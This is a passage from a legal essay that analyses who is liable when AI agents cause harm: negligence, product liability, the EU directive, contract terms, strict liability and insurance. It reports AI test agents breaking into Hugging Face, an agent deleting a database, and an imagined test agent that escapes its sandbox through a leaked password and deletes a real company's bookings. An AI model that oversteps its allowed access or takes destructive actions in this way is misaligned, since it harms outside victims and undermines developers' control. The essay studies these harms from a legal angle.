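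Courts usually don't admit improvements that a defendant makes after an accident as proof that it was negligent. The rule exists so that companies don't hesitate to fix things. It would stop PocketOS from using Railway's new deletion delay to prove negligence, although PocketOS could still point to the delay that Railway's website already had. Once such a fix is public, other companies also have a harder time claiming that nobody had thought of it.

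Proving the right kind of loss may be the hardest part. Negligence law generally doesn't compensate financial losses unless they follow from an injury or damaged property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak lost customers when residents moved away, and the California Supreme Court held that they could not recover the lost income in negligence. The law is unsettled on whether deleted data count as damaged property. It is harder to argue that copied data have been damaged, because the owner still has them.

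### Is an agent a defective product?

The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. In California, a claimant can show that a design is defective because it is less safe than ordinary users expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

American courts have often treated software as a service, which takes it outside these rules, but that is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas it expressed. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) likewise alleges defective design and failure to warn. An agent that deletes a database should be easier to treat as a product than a chatbot that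 gives bad advice, because the claim is about what the software did.

A claimant would also have to identify the defective part. The model's developer could blame the scaffold for running a dangerous command, and the scaffold's maker could blame the model for writing it. The tests by Qu and colleagues would help a claimant against the scaffold's maker, because the gap they found between products running the same Claude model suggests a safer design was available. The maker of the riskier product could reply that customers chose it because it interrupts them less.

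The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the rules based on the 1985 directive. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant can't normally sue a company on the new directive alone.

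The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer that still controls its software remains liable for defects that an update introduces or that a missing safety update leaves in place. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the presumed defect or link is likely.

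The directive would not help Hugging Face or PocketOS, the companies harmed in 2026, because only individuals can claim under it. It also excludes the loss or corruption of data used professionally. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers of unpredictable models will probably rely on this defence often.

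### Is a company liable for its agent's acts?

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". This sounds like the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully.

The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs doesn't fit AI agents well. In law, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act for somebody else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The rule also applies only if the employee did something legally wrong, and the law doesn't recognise wrongs by software.

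A company can still be liable when the law treats its program as a tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information that the airline's chatbot gave about refunds. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, because the chatbot was part of its website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The case is a poor guide to a break-in, because Air Canada had offered its chatbot to customers as a source of information, while OpenAI never offered its test agents to Hugging Face.

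### What users sign away

A user whose agent deletes a database will usually have agreed to terms that limit what they can claim from the provider. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individual users supplied the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A user paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 under such a cap, even if rebuilding the database cost $50,000. Business contracts often also require the customer to cover claims that outsiders bring over its use of the product.

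California doesn't let a company use contract terms like these to escape responsibility for fraud, deliberate injury or breaking the law. The EU directive doesn't let a manufacturer use them to exclude its liability to an injured person. Neither rule would be much help to a small American business with an ordinary negligence claim.

Terms between a company and its customer don't bind other people, who can sue regardless of what the terms say. A contract could even make a developer liable. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so if Hugging Face's terms of use forbade unauthorised access, it might have a claim for breach of contract. Hugging Face wouldn't need to prove that OpenAI was careless, but it would have to show that the terms covered what the agents did without using OpenAI's account.

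### One accident, two claims

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to build a hacking test for an AI agent, with a fictional travel agency as the target. The contractor leaves an internet connection open by mistake. The agent finds a real travel agency with almost the same name, gets in with a leaked password and deletes its bookings. Restoring them costs $200,000, and the agency loses another $300,000 in sales. An independent reviewer could have found the mistake for $20,000.

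Judge Learned Hand proposed a simple test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If a careful company would have put the chance at 2% before the summer of 2026, the expected loss was $10,000, and skipping the check was defensible. If the published incidents should have raised its estimate to 10%, the expected loss is $50,000, and skipping the check was negligent. These are invented figures, and judges rarely have reliable numbers to put into the formula. It still shows how other companies' disclosures can make the same shortcut negligent.

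The agency can easily show that the check would have prevented the loss. Under California's AB 316, the developer can't argue in its defense that the agent chose its target by itself. The developer can still point to the contractor's mistake and to the agency's failure to change a leaked password. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the contractor and 10% on the agency. The award falls by 10% to $450,000. Under California's rules for financial losses, the agency can collect all of it from either the developer or the contractor, who then settle their shares between themselves. But if the court decides that the bookings weren't property, the agency may get nothing.

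The product claim looks worse, because the developer never put this agent on the market. It would improve if the agent were already on sale, or if the victim were a private person who had lost family photographs:

| Victim and agent | Strict product liability in California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agency, unreleased test agent | Probably not | No |
| Travel agency, agent on sale | Possibly, if deleted data count as property | No |
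| Private person, agent on sale | Possibly, with the same difficulty | Yes, if the agent was defective and reached the market after 9 December 2026 |

Strict product liability is therefore least useful for accidents in testing, when developers are most likely to have switched safeguards off.

### Should whoever runs the agent always pay?

Newport wants regulators to impose "stringent liability standards" for any damage caused by agents running in a loop. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told the Los Angeles Times that a tiger's owner is responsible if the cage has no lock. The traditional rule for tigers is stricter and makes the keeper liable for any injury the tiger causes, even if the cage was securely locked. This rule, called strict liability, also applies to activities such as blasting with explosives.

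The case for holding AI companies strictly liable for their agents, as the law does with people who keep tigers, is that victims can't see inside a company and will struggle to prove which precaution it missed. Strict liability would also make a company consider whether a test is worth running, as well as how carefully to run it. LASST complains that OpenAI is "externalizing the harms" of its decisions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Strict liability would make the company pay for those harms.

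But if the rule applied to everyone who runs an agent, it would cover the online shop as well as OpenAI, and the shop knows far less about the danger. A narrower version could cover only developers and hacking tests. Even then, a company that had to pay for every incident it found would have a reason not to look for them. Anthropic discovered its first three break-ins by searching its own records, and Mondaq notes that two of the three victims had not detected the activity themselves.

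Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a more general approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They worry that people could use AI to avoid every rule that depends on intent, so they would judge AI programs by objective standards. A court could presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or could ask whether its behaviour met a standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies behind the program would be responsible for the result.

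Under this approach, a court could treat the July attack as intentional without inferring anything from the agents' chain of thought. The approach would also close the gap in LASST's claim if a legislature or court applied it to hacking law. But a careful company can still run an agent that behaves badly. Making the company pay anyway would amount to strict liability, while making it pay only when it was careless would add little to negligence law. Ayres and Balkin accept that different areas of law may need different standards, which is sensible for compensation. Presuming intent is much harder to justify in criminal law, where a defendant could go to prison without having intended anything.

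Liability has little effect if the company can't pay. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has therefore proposed combining strict liability with mandatory insurance for AI developers. Insurers could charge developers more for running tests without monitoring, which would give them an immediate reason to add it. But insurers base their prices on past losses, and there are few so far. Insurance also depends on most customers not claiming in the same year, and one faulty model can cause thousands of losses at once.

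Mandatory incident reporting would give insurers and courts better information. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these mainly as deaths, serious damage and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that mostly copied files might not qualify.

Reports can also become evidence against the company that makes them. LASST built much of its complaint from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, and California uses OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. Companies may respond by writing less down. American law partly addresses this problem in aviation by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of damages suits, while letting victims use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would protect investigators' judgement about causes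 without hiding the records victims need. California has had trouble getting those records, and alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.
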